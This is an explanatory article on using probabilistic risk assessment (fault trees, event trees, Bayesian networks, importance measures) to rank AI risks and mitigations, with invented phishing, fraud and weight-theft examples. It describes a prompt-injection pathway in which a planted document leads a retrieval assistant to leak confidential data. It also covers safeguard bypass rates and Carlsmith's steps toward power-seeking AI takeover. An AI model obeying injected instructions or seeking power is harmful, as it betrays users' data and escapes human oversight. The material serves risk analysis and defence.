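# Using probabilistic risk assessment to rank the sources of AI risk and choose mitigations

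## What probabilistic risk assessment is and why it is applied to AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for listing the ways a harm can occur, estimating the likelihood and severity of each, and combining these estimates into an overall risk. Engineers developed it for nuclear reactors and spacecraft, where the worst accidents are too rare for their likelihood to be estimated from past cases. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups published ways of applying it to harms that advanced AI systems could cause or make easier, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over an AI system. Because PRA breaks the overall risk into parts, an analyst can see which part contributes most and where a given effort would reduce the risk most.

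### Three questions

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) supplied the definition of risk that writers on AI risk still cite. It says a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people and the certain death of one person both have an expected loss of one life, yet few people would consider them the same risk. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) similarly argues that an expected value doesn't give a risk-averse decision maker enough information, because such a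 person gives extra weight to extreme losses. Kaplan and Garrick proposed using a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of a loss at least that large.

They defined probability as a degree of belief, distinct from frequency, which is the measurable outcome of repeated trials. To set the scale, they imagined a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has in drawing number 632 or lower. An analyst can use the same scale for an event that has never happened. They wrote that when data are short, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". This matters a good deal for AI because most inputs are expert judgement.

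Kaplan and Garrick also responded to critics of an early reactor study, who had argued that every analysis is incomplete because the list of possible scenarios is infinite. They agreed, and proposed a final category, "other", whose probability the analyst sets from whatever evidence exists, including the fact that nothing in that category has happened yet.

### A phishing example

Suppose a criminal group wants to take over staff email accounts at a company, and uses AI to write messages that trick employees into entering their passwords on a fake login page. The group tries a commercial model, which its developer hosts behind safeguards, and an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The open-weight model has no safeguards but may write less convincing messages. The numbers below are invented for illustration and apply to a single campaign.

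| Event | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| The hosted model's safeguards fail and it writes usable messages | 0.10 |
| The open-weight model writes usable messages | 0.05 |
| The company's mail filter lets a message through | 0.20 |
| An employee who receives it enters a password | 0.30 |
| The security team misses the intruder | 0.10 |

Each row is a pathway component, which is a single event, condition or barrier with its own probability. A pathway is a sequence of such events leading from a source of risk to a harm.

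To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts from the top event, the undesired event whose probability she wants to estimate, and works backwards to its causes. Here the top event is the takeover of a staff account. Logic gates show how the causes combine. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. A takeover requires usable messages AND a filter that misses one AND an employee who responds. Usable messages can come from the hosted model OR the open-weight model. The tree therefore has two minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event, which differ only in the source of the messages.

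Along a pathway, probabilities multiply. The general rule is

*p*(A and B) = *p*(A) × *p*(B given A),

and the word "given" carries much of the weight. The 0.30 in the table has to be the chance that an employee falls for a message that has already got past the filter. Such messages are probably more convincing than the average phishing email, so a figure from all phishing emails could be too low. With the table's numbers, the pathway through the hosted model has a probability of 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006, and the one through the open-weight model 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.003.

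To combine pathways, the exact rule for two of them is

*p*(A or B) = *p*(A) + *p*(B) − *p*(A and B).

When the probabilities are small, analysts usually drop the last term and add the others. This gives 0.009 here, against an exact value of 0.0087 if the two sources of messages succeed or fail independently. The approximation overestimates the total, and it is unusable for likely events, since two pathways at 0.6 each would add up to 1.2, above the maximum of 1. The overlap is 0.0003, much larger than the 0.000018 that multiplying 0.006 by 0.003 would give, because both pathways run through the same filter and the same staff.

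An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event and branches at each point where a defence works or fails. Suppose the initiating event is that the attackers send usable messages. In 80% of cases the filter stops them. In 14% a message arrives and nobody responds. In 5.4% an employee gives up a password but the security team locks the account in time, and in the remaining 0.6% the intruder stays and steals data. Multiplying this 0.6% by 0.145, the chance that the attackers have usable messages, gives about 0.0009, or nine campaigns in ten thousand. The event tree therefore distinguishes a nuisance from a serious loss, which the fault tree does not do because it has a single top event.

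Analysts commonly use the two together, with an event tree for the sequence of events and fault trees for the chance that each safety system in it fails (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, 2025). A bow-tie diagram combines them, with the fault tree on the left, the event tree on the right, and the critical event, here the account takeover, in the middle where they meet. In an example from the same paper, the critical event is that people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. Testing for anomalous behaviour and limits on computing resources are to the left of that event, and an internationally coordinated shutdown is to the right.

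### Barriers and uncertain inputs

A control is any measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm. In a risk model, it appears as a barrier at one point on a pathway. Analysts measure a barrier's quality by its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed. The mail filter's failure probability is 0.20. Halving it would halve the risk from both pathways, while halving the failure probability of the hosted model's safeguards would not change the risk from the open-weight pathway.

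A pump or valve faces much the same demand each time, but the demand on an AI safeguard depends on who is trying to get past it. The same refusal training may stop nearly all casual users but far fewer experts. Attackers also learn from their failures. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where an attacker's 101st attempt draws on the 100 that failed, so a calculation that treats attempts as independent repetitions will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

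Nobody would know the numbers in the table exactly, so Monte Carlo simulation replaces each fixed number with a range. A computer draws a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. One draw might set the failure probabilities at 0.25 for the hosted safeguards, 0.10 for the filter and 0.40 for the employee's response, which gives a takeover probability of about 1.2%. Another might set them at 0.04, 0.30 and 0.10, which gives about 0.3%. The results form a distribution, and its width shows how uncertain the total is.

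Simulation carries the experts' uncertainty through the calculation but adds no information, so Touzet and colleagues are generous in presenting it as a way to compensate for scarce data. It can also understate the spread of results if the computer draws each input independently, which assumes that the inputs are unrelated. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write that most current AI risk models make this assumption, which they think is rarely justified. Checking it is laborious because a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs to examine.

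### Where the method came from

H. A. Watson devised the fault tree at Bell Laboratories in 1962 to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, trace the prominence of probabilistic risk assessment in aerospace to the Apollo programme. But one calculation gave such low odds of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home that NASA avoided such work until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The method was adopted sooner in nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The commission expanded its research on the method after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

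### What capability thresholds leave out

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly manage severe risks with capability thresholds. A company tests what a model can do and applies stronger controls if the model reaches a level the company set beforehand, such as giving "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. (Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, scale or impact that comes from using AI.) Jackson and colleagues object that these tests establish whether a capability exists but not how likely or severe the resulting harm would be, so the results are not enough to judge whether the controls are in proportion to the threat. Touzet and colleagues similarly argue that developers have been treating capability scores as the output of a risk model, when they are an input.

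Kaplan and Garrick's distinction between a hazard and a risk applies well to AI. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat and small in a liner. A capability score measures the hazard from an AI system, but the risk also depends on the safeguards in place.

In the phishing example, how much the hosted model's safeguards reduce risk depends on what open-weight models can do. Suppose the hosted model crosses a threshold for writing deceptive messages, and its developer improves the safeguards, cutting their probability of failure from 0.10 to 0.01. The chance of an account takeover falls from 0.87% to 0.36%, a reduction of 59%. Now suppose that open-weight models have improved and write usable messages half the time instead of one time in twenty. The same change to the safeguards then lowers the risk from 3.3% to 3.0%, a reduction of 8%. The hosted model's capability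 score and the control it triggers are the same in both cases.

Thresholds have two advantages. A developer can test a model's capabilities before release, whereas no one can observe the probability of a catastrophe that has not occurred, and a threshold that triggers a needlessly strong control still errs on the side of safety. The case against relying on thresholds also comes largely from people who build the alternative. Papadatos and Murray co-wrote both papers just cited, and their organisation, SaferAI, develops quantitative risk models. Touzet and colleagues concede that people can trust numbers more than they should, especially when the numbers look precise. They make a fairly modest claim for quantification, that it helps identify the steps at which AI adds most to the likelihood or severity of harm, and so where to develop mitigations first.

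### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Regulation has given developers another reason to model risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appeared on 10 July 2025. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act, and says that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it is adequate for that purpose. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta was not listed.

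That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, covers the most advanced models. Its Measure 3.3 requires signatories to carry out "systemic risk modelling" with methods that are at least "state-of-the-art". The glossary describes this modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise, which is close to the first half of a PRA. Jackson and colleagues complain that the Code does not define the state of the art. The glossary does define it, as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", but names no method, so a developer could not tell from the definition whether a fault tree would qualify.

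Measure 3.4 of the Code also requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate may be qualitative, such as a risk score of "moderate". A company with only a qualitative estimate can't calculate which barrier matters most. Measure 4.1 still has signatories define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, with risk estimates as an optional addition. Measure 7.3 comes closest to measuring what controls achieve. It requires a company's report to the EU's AI Office to compare the risk with mitigations in place against the risk when evaluators draw out the model's full capabilities. The Code therefore allows PRA and gives companies some incentive to use it, but doesn't require it.

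### Dividing the route to harm

The method has to be adapted for AI. An engineer assessing a power grid can draw its generators, transformers and breakers, note how they connect, and combine their failure rates, which are known or can be modelled. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this step fails for modern AI because a neural network can't be divided into components with separate functions and failure rates. Its internal structure comes from training rather than a designer's specification, and further training can change it after an assessment is complete. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself during operation.

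AI risk assessors also have less past experience to draw on. Paté-Cornell recalls that engineers designing the first nuclear power plants could use data from the reactors in US Navy submarines, which were similar enough to be useful. AI has no such predecessor, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

AI assessments therefore break the route to harm into steps, but don't break down the AI model itself. The steps are events outside the model, such as an attacker making an attempt, a safeguard failing, or a target's defences missing the intrusion. Analysts can assess each one from tests, past incidents or expert judgement, even when nobody can explain why the model produced a particular answer. In the phishing example, the AI model has no row of its own in the table, but it affects the first two probabilities, and also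 the fourth if better-written messages persuade more employees to enter their passwords.

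## How an AI risk is divided into pathway components

A pathway component can be an event, a barrier or a quantity, such as the number of criminal groups that attempt an attack. The facts of a case rarely settle how to divide a route to harm into components, so analysts have to decide where one event ends and the next begins. For example, they can treat "the attacker gets into the network" as one component or split it into five, and that choice affects which component ranks highest.

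### Starting from the AI system

Wisakanto and colleagues designed their PRA for AI framework to cover many kinds of harm, though in less detail. Assessors work through a checklist of hazards grouped into four top-level classes. Capabilities are what the AI system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows about risky subjects, such as biochemistry or software vulnerabilities. Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings through which it can act, such as unrestricted internet access. Impact domains are where harm occurs, such as people's privacy, public institutions or ecosystems. A pathway begins in one of the first three classes and ends in an impact domain.

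Assessors trace pathways both forward and backward. Working forward, they might start with advanced reasoning, ask whether it could help someone exploit a software vulnerability, and follow the consequences to a failure of critical infrastructure. Working backward, they might start with the manipulation of a whole population and ask what it would require, which leads them to psychological modelling and then to knowledge of human behaviour.

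In one of the framework's examples, an AI assistant searches a company's document store before it answers a question (retrieval-augmented generation). The pathway starts with the assistant's capability to take in documents from outside. This creates a hazard, because an attacker can submit a document with hidden instructions. The system processes the document and adds it to the store. Later, an employee asks a routine question, and the assistant retrieves the document, follows the instructions, and forwards confidential data to an outsider. The harm is a breach of privacy. Wisakanto and colleagues attach no numbers to this pathway, but each transition could have a probability and most could have a barrier. For example, the company could screen documents on entry, train the assistant to ignore instructions in retrieved text, or block messages to outside addresses.

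In its simplest form, the calculation of a pathway's likelihood is

*p*(harm) = *p*(capability exists) × *p*(misuse, given the capability) × *p*(harm, given misuse).

Test results provide evidence about individual steps in a pathway. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, an assessor can cite this as partial evidence for the step where an attacker bypasses the safeguards, after considering how closely the test resembled a real attack.

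The assessor then assigns the result one of nine likelihood levels and one of six severity levels. The highest likelihood level covers odds between 1:1 and 1:10, and the lowest covers odds below one in a trillion. Severity ranges from marginal harm to global catastrophe. A spreadsheet converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9 and produces a report card showing the highest risk level for each part of the checklist. If several assessors still disagree after comparing their reasoning, they use the highest estimate. A separate log contains the assumptions and evidence behind each scenario.

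The framework helps assessors look for bottlenecks in two ways. While searching for hazards, they imagine one property of the AI system at its highest plausible level, with the others unchanged, and ask what new harms become possible. Once they have a pathway, they look for a prerequisite so hard to meet that it limits the probability of the whole pathway. In the document example, there would be such a limit if the assistant couldn't send anything outside the company. Assessors must also record how much each estimate would change if a critical assumption were wrong.

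Wisakanto and colleagues say that organisations can use the results to find the components that contribute most to risk and target mitigations accordingly. But they don't give a formula for a component's contribution, and the report card is too coarse to show it. A control that lowers a scenario's probability fourfold, from 0.4 to 0.1, changes the odds from 1:1.5 to 1:9, but both are in the top band, so the card would look the same. Because the card reports the highest level rather than a sum, removing one of two equally bad scenarios would not change it either. To rank components, an analyst would have to go back to the estimates logged for each step. When the paper appeared, the workbook was an alpha version in its first user tests, and the case studies were still to come.

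### Starting from an equation

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, regard the framework's supply of scenarios as systematic but "potentially overwhelming". Their own method covers fewer scenarios and puts a number on every part. For the deliberate misuse of AI, they write the yearly risk as

number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success.

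The invented figures below are for a type of fraud that AI makes somewhat easier.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 40 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $2.0 million | $6.3 million |

Expected damage roughly triples, and the largest single cause is that each group makes twice as many attempts. A test of how well the AI model writes fraudulent messages would mainly inform the success rate in the third row, which rises by only a fifth. If the developer could hold attempts at 20 per group by limiting how much each account can generate, expected damage would fall to about $3.2 million, whereas returning the success rate to 0.010 would reduce it only to about $5.3 million.

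The method has six steps: analysts choose scenarios, model each one, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators of what an AI model can do, ask experts how those indicators would change the estimates, and combine the results by Monte Carlo simulation. To choose scenarios, they combine types of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity this gave 560 combinations, and the analysts kept a small set they judged most relevant based on past data, plausibility and the likely effects of AI.

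The indicators are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The analysts ask experts to imagine an AI model that can reliably solve a given task but usually fails at harder ones, and to estimate how likely attackers with this model would be to complete a certain step. The analysts repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty and draw a curve through the answers. They can then use the curve to estimate a new model's effect on that step from its benchmark score. The experts give a lowest and highest plausible value as well as a best guess, discuss their answers as a group, and then revise them.

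This gives each component a number that someone can later dispute, but one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models as experts. To check whether human reviewers were paying attention, they sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert in a field with many past incidents. Murray and colleagues have applied the method mainly to cyberattacks, in a set of nine models, and they don't claim that it works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market.

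### Bayesian networks

The fraud table gives each factor one value under each condition, which doesn't work for barriers whose strength depends on what they face. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence. It is a diagram whose nodes are variables, each with a set of possible states, and whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to judge when an AI model makes cyberattacks intolerably more dangerous.

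Their example network for phishing includes both the attacker's advantages and the company's defences. The AI model's skill with language is one node and technical email filtering is another, and both help determine whether an employee opens a malicious email. Because each defence is its own node, an analyst can change its state and see how the outcome changes.

Each node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of the node's states for every combination of states of its parents (the nodes with arrows leading into it). The network in the paper is only an illustration, so the values here are invented.

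| Quality of writing | Mail filter | Probability that the employee opens the email |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Basic | 0.10 |
| Ordinary | Advanced | 0.02 |
| Expert | Basic | 0.30 |
| Expert | Advanced | 0.15 |

The advanced filter removes 80% of the risk from ordinary emails but only half from expert ones. Suppose half of the emails are of expert quality. With the basic filter, the chance that an employee opens one is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20, and with the advanced filter it is 0.085, a reduction of about 58%. If AI raises the share of expert emails to 90%, the chances are 0.28 and 0.137, a reduction of about 51%. A model with one fixed failure probability for the filter would not show this drop in the filter's effectiveness.

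The same table can also be used to reason from an outcome to its probable causes. Suppose half the emails are expert and an employee with the basic filter has opened one. The probability that it was expert is then 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 75%. Jackson and colleagues see this kind of reasoning as a main use of the networks, along with updating the estimates as new evidence arrives.

These tables grow quickly because each additional parent multiplies the number of rows. If every parent has two states, a node with two parents needs four rows and a node with ten needs 1,024. Tables also grow when nodes have more states. Jackson and colleagues give one of their nodes, the increase in phishing volume due to AI, four states. If such a node had three parents with four states each, its table would have 64 rows, and each row would need three probabilities (the fourth follows because they sum to 1). That one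 node would require 192 judgements, and nobody would have any data for many of the combinations.

Analysts can shrink a table by assuming a simple rule for how the parents combine. Murray and colleagues, who also use a Bayesian network to combine their estimates, describe one called the noisy OR gate. Each cause has a probability *p* of producing the effect by itself, and the effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

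*p*(effect) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Ten causes then need ten numbers instead of 1,024, but each cause has to act independently of the others, which rules out the sort of interaction between writing and filter shown above. The ability to represent such interactions makes a Bayesian network attractive for ranking controls, but it also takes the most work to fill in.

Jackson and colleagues collect evidence that could inform the nodes. In one study they cite, a system that automatically researched targets and wrote phishing emails achieved a 54% click-through rate, about the same as human experts and well above the 12% for ordinary phishing. A language model in the same study detected 97.25% of the phishing messages with no false alarms. But a click rate from a study can't go directly into a table, because it depends on who received the emails and which filters they had passed.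 Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities, and they call their own working models toys.

They prefer these networks to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically requires established historical data. That contrast is overstated, since Murray and colleagues run their simulations on ranges supplied by experts. Their simulations also run on a network, so analysts don't have to choose between the two techniques.

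### How finely to divide

Dividing a pathway more finely helps because an expert can estimate one small step more easily than a large one that mixes several considerations. A small step is also more likely to match a benchmark or a particular control. Murray and colleagues add that a detailed model gives more information about which steps are critical.

But it also affects the scores. Suppose one analyst divides a data theft into two steps, logging in to a network, with a probability of 0.25, and then escaping detection, with a probability of 0.40. The total risk is 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. Another analyst splits the login into stealing a password and then getting past a second security check, each with a probability of 0.50. Since 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, the total is still 0.10. Both analysts then score each component by how much the total falls when that component's probability drops by five percentage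 points.

| Component | Probability | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Login as one step** | | |
| Log in | 0.25 | 0.0200 |
| Escape detection | 0.40 | 0.0125 |
| **Login as two steps** | | |
| Steal a password | 0.50 | 0.0100 |
| Pass the second check, given the password | 0.50 | 0.0100 |
| Escape detection | 0.40 | 0.0125 |

The most important component is the login in the first version and detection in the second, even though the attack and the defences are the same. Lowering a probability by five percentage points removes a fifth of 0.25 but only a tenth of 0.50, so dividing the login step halved the score of each part. Halving any one step in a chain halves the total, so a score based on halving each probability would have avoided the reversal, but it would also have ranked every component equally.

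Comparing actual controls is safer than comparing component scores. The scores depend on how the pathway is divided, but the value of a control doesn't, as long as the analyst translates it correctly into each model. Suppose the company can buy a better second check that lowers the probability of getting past it from 0.50 to 0.40. In the detailed model, this lowers the total risk from 0.10 to 0.08. In the simpler model, it lowers the login probability from 0.25 to 0.20, and the total risk again falls to 0.08.

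Finer models can also be less accurate. When experts estimate a broad step, such as whether a government's hackers will get into a system, they can draw on how often this happens by any means. If the analyst divides that step into particular routes, the experts have to estimate each one, and the model will omit some real routes. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate the smaller steps, in which case multiplying their estimates gives a probability that doesn't correspond to any attack they had in mind.

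Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing once an expert can estimate each step and the model captures each way AI could affect it. They leave out steps that help an attacker but aren't necessary, and steps that would count the same failure twice. They also keep a step whole when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds. In the example above, a company with good records of break-ins but no records of how the intruders got past each check would do better to keep the single figure of 0.25.

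### The objection to long chains

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He divided the risk into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The best-known dispute about dividing an AI risk concerns this estimate.

| Step | Probability |
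|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic position | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 0.80 |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 |
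| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 |

The product is about 0.05. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Critics suspect that such a format produces low numbers whatever the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's route to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump's win doesn't by itself prove that the forecast was bad, but the reasoning had a weakness. A candidate who has survived five stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. People find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier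 steps have happened, so they tend to give later steps the probabilities that seem right today.

Experts are also reluctant to call a step nearly certain, and in a long chain, a little caution at each step can greatly lower the overall estimate. Ten steps that each have a probability of 0.95 give an overall probability of 0.60, but if an expert puts each step at 0.85, the result is 0.20.

Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the risk far higher, argues in *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)* (2022) that it is a good outcome, rather than a bad one, that needs many things to go right. These include the technical work, the conduct of the organisations involved and the state of the wider world. If four such requirements each have a probability of 0.7, the chance of a good outcome is 0.24 and the chance of a bad one is 0.76. Each step in this calculation and in Carlsmith's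 could seem plausible on its own, even though the two give very different estimates of the risk.

Defenders of the method can reply that multiplying the probabilities is correct for any number of steps, provided each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, as Carlsmith's are meant to be. A critic who thinks the total is too low should be able to identify which probability is wrong, which a single overall guess would not allow.

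Judging a whole sequence at once, by contrast, tends to bias the estimate upward. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble put back after the draw. Most chose the seven draws, although that bet had a 48% chance of winning and the single draw had a 50% chance. The high probability of each draw made the whole sequence seem more likely than it was. An unaided guess about a long sequence may therefore be too high, while a product of cautious guesses is too low, so it helps to make both estimates and investigate any large gap. Another check is to write a chain for the opposite outcome. Carlsmith's 0.05 and the 0.24 above should add up to 1 if they cover every possibility, but they add up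 to only 0.29.

An expert who sets a step's probability too low distorts the ranking of steps as well as the total risk. In a chain, the five-point score used above is highest for the least likely step, so an underestimated step will look like the best place to intervene. In Carlsmith's chain, the difficulty of building systems that don't seek power has a probability of 0.40 and shares first place. A critic who puts it at 0.90 would move it to second from last, so the two would disagree about what to work on.

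Better conditional estimates still leave out any route that the chain doesn't describe. Carlsmith's figure covers one kind of catastrophe by one route, so other routes would have to be added to get the total risk from AI. Engineers account for missing routes with a leak term, the probability that the harm occurs by some route not in the model. It is similar to Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other" scenarios. In the earlier phishing example, strengthening the hosted model's safeguards tenfold cut the risk of an account takeover by 59%. If there is also a 3% chance that the attackers get usable messages by an unlisted route, the same improvement cuts the risk by 49%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a leak term is important, but set it to zero in their first models for simplicity.

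## Measures of how much a component contributes to risk

An importance measure is a formula that scores how much one component matters to the total risk. A simple example is the score used above for the data theft, which is the fall in total risk when a component's probability drops by five percentage points. The four standard measures in reliability engineering are Birnbaum importance, Fussell-Vesely importance, risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth. They can rank the same components in different orders because each measures something different. Their definitions also vary slightly between writers, as Rausand warns in *Component Importance*, a set of slides for his textbook on system reliability. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

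### Two pathways to one harm

Suppose a developer offers an AI model over the internet, and the top event is that criminals use it in a serious attack within the next year. They could misuse the hosted model. For this to work, they have to make an attempt, the filter that blocks dangerous answers has to fail, and the developer's monitoring of suspicious accounts has to miss them. Alternatively, they could steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and run a copy without safeguards. With invented probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps in its pathway, the risks are:

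- misuse: 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.020
- theft: 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008
- total: 0.028

Adding the pathways slightly overstates the total, which would be 0.0278 if they were independent.

The measures compare this present total, *R*, with the total in two extreme cases. *R*₀ is the total if the component's event never happens, and *R*₁ is the total if it always happens. For a barrier, the event is a failure, so *R*₀ is the total with a perfect barrier and *R*₁ is the total with no barrier. A perfect filter would leave only the theft pathway, so the filter's *R*₀ is 0.008. Its *R*₁ is 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.008 = 0.208.

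| Component | Probability | *R*₀ | *R*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | | | |
| Criminals attempt misuse | 0.40 | 0.008 | 0.058 |
| Filter fails | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.208 |
| Monitoring misses them | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| **Theft** | | | |
| Criminals steal the weights | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.820 |
| They use the weights successfully | 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.030 |

### Birnbaum importance

Birnbaum importance is the change in total risk per unit change in a component's probability:

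Birnbaum importance = *R*₁ − *R*₀.

Birnbaum importance is named after Zygmund William Birnbaum, who proposed it in 1969. The filter scores 0.208 − 0.008 = 0.20, so lowering its failure probability by one percentage point lowers the total risk by 0.2 percentage points. If the other probabilities stay fixed, the total risk rises linearly with the filter's failure probability, and Birnbaum importance is the slope of that line. The earlier five-point score is therefore Birnbaum importance multiplied by 0.05. Birnbaum importance also depends on how finely the analyst divides a pathway.

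Rausand gives a second interpretation. Birnbaum importance is the probability that a component is critical, meaning that everything else is in such a state that this component decides the outcome. The filter is critical when criminals attempt misuse and monitoring would miss them, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The theft is critical when the thieves would be able to use the weights, which has a probability of 0.8. (Strictly, the other pathway must also not have caused the harm already, which lowers the figures slightly.)

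Within the misuse pathway, the filter scores five times as high as monitoring, although it is already the stronger barrier. Any one barrier on a pathway can prevent the harm, so improving one helps only when the others fail. Improving the filter helps in the half of cases where monitoring would miss the criminals, while improving monitoring helps only in the 10% where the filter fails. The usual advice to strengthen the weakest link suits a system that works only if every part works. Rausand shows that Birnbaum importance in such a system is highest for the least reliable part. When one working part is enough, as with these barriers, it is highest for the most reliable part.

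A component's Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on its own probability. If the chance of theft were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, theft would still score 0.8 and rank first, even though eliminating it would reduce the total risk by only 0.4%. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025), a review, recommends Birnbaum importance for finding critical components and suppliers in computer networks. It also describes a score that combines Birnbaum importance with each component's own risk.

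Birnbaum importance can also help an analyst decide which estimates to refine. Rausand suggests starting with rough figures, calculating the scores, and spending most of the remaining time on better data for the components that score highest. In the example, an error of half a percentage point in the probability of theft changes the total by 0.004, while the same error for monitoring changes it by 0.0002. Experts with limited time should probably spend more of it on the estimate for theft.

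In a larger model, an analyst can find *R*₀ and *R*₁ by running the simulation twice for each component, which is slow. Borgonovo and Smith (2025), in *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations*, avoid the extra runs by sorting the results of a single simulation. Among the runs in which a component failed, they find the proportion in which the system also failed. They then subtract the corresponding proportion for the runs in which the component worked, which gives an estimate of Birnbaum importance. In their test the components failed independently. If two barriers tended to fail together, the estimate for each would include some of the other's effect.

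### Fussell-Vesely importance

Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the total risk that passes through a component:

Fussell-Vesely importance = probability of the pathways that include the component ÷ *R*.

Each misuse component scores 0.020 ÷ 0.028 = 0.71, and each theft component scores 0.008 ÷ 0.028 = 0.29. In this example, multiplying a component's Birnbaum importance by its own probability and dividing by the total gives the same scores. For theft, this is 0.8 × 0.01 ÷ 0.028 = 0.29. Because the score includes the component's own probability, a very unlikely theft no longer ranks first.

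A four-part system in Borgonovo and Smith's paper shows the difference. It has two parallel lines, each with a pump and a valve, and it fails only if both lines fail. Over 24 hours, a pump has a 6.9% chance of failing and a valve a 4.7% chance. All four parts have nearly the same Birnbaum importance, because losing any of them disables one line. But each pump has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.61 and each valve only 0.41, because pumps fail more often.

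These shares don't add up to 1. In the AI example they add up to 2.71, because the risk from a pathway counts once for every component on it. It would therefore be wrong to say that the filter causes 71% of the risk and everything else causes 29%. (Shapley values, which come from game theory, do divide a total into shares that add up.)

Different definitions of Fussell-Vesely importance can also give different rankings. Borgonovo and Smith define it as the probability that a component has failed, given that the system has failed. This makes no difference for their pumps and valves, but it does in the AI example. If the five events are independent, monitoring scores 0.86, the attempt 0.83 and the filter 0.74, so the tie disappears. Monitoring comes first only because it fails so often that it will often have failed by coincidence in a year when stolen weights caused the harm. The share of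 risk passing through a component is a more useful definition for choosing controls because it doesn't count such coincidences.

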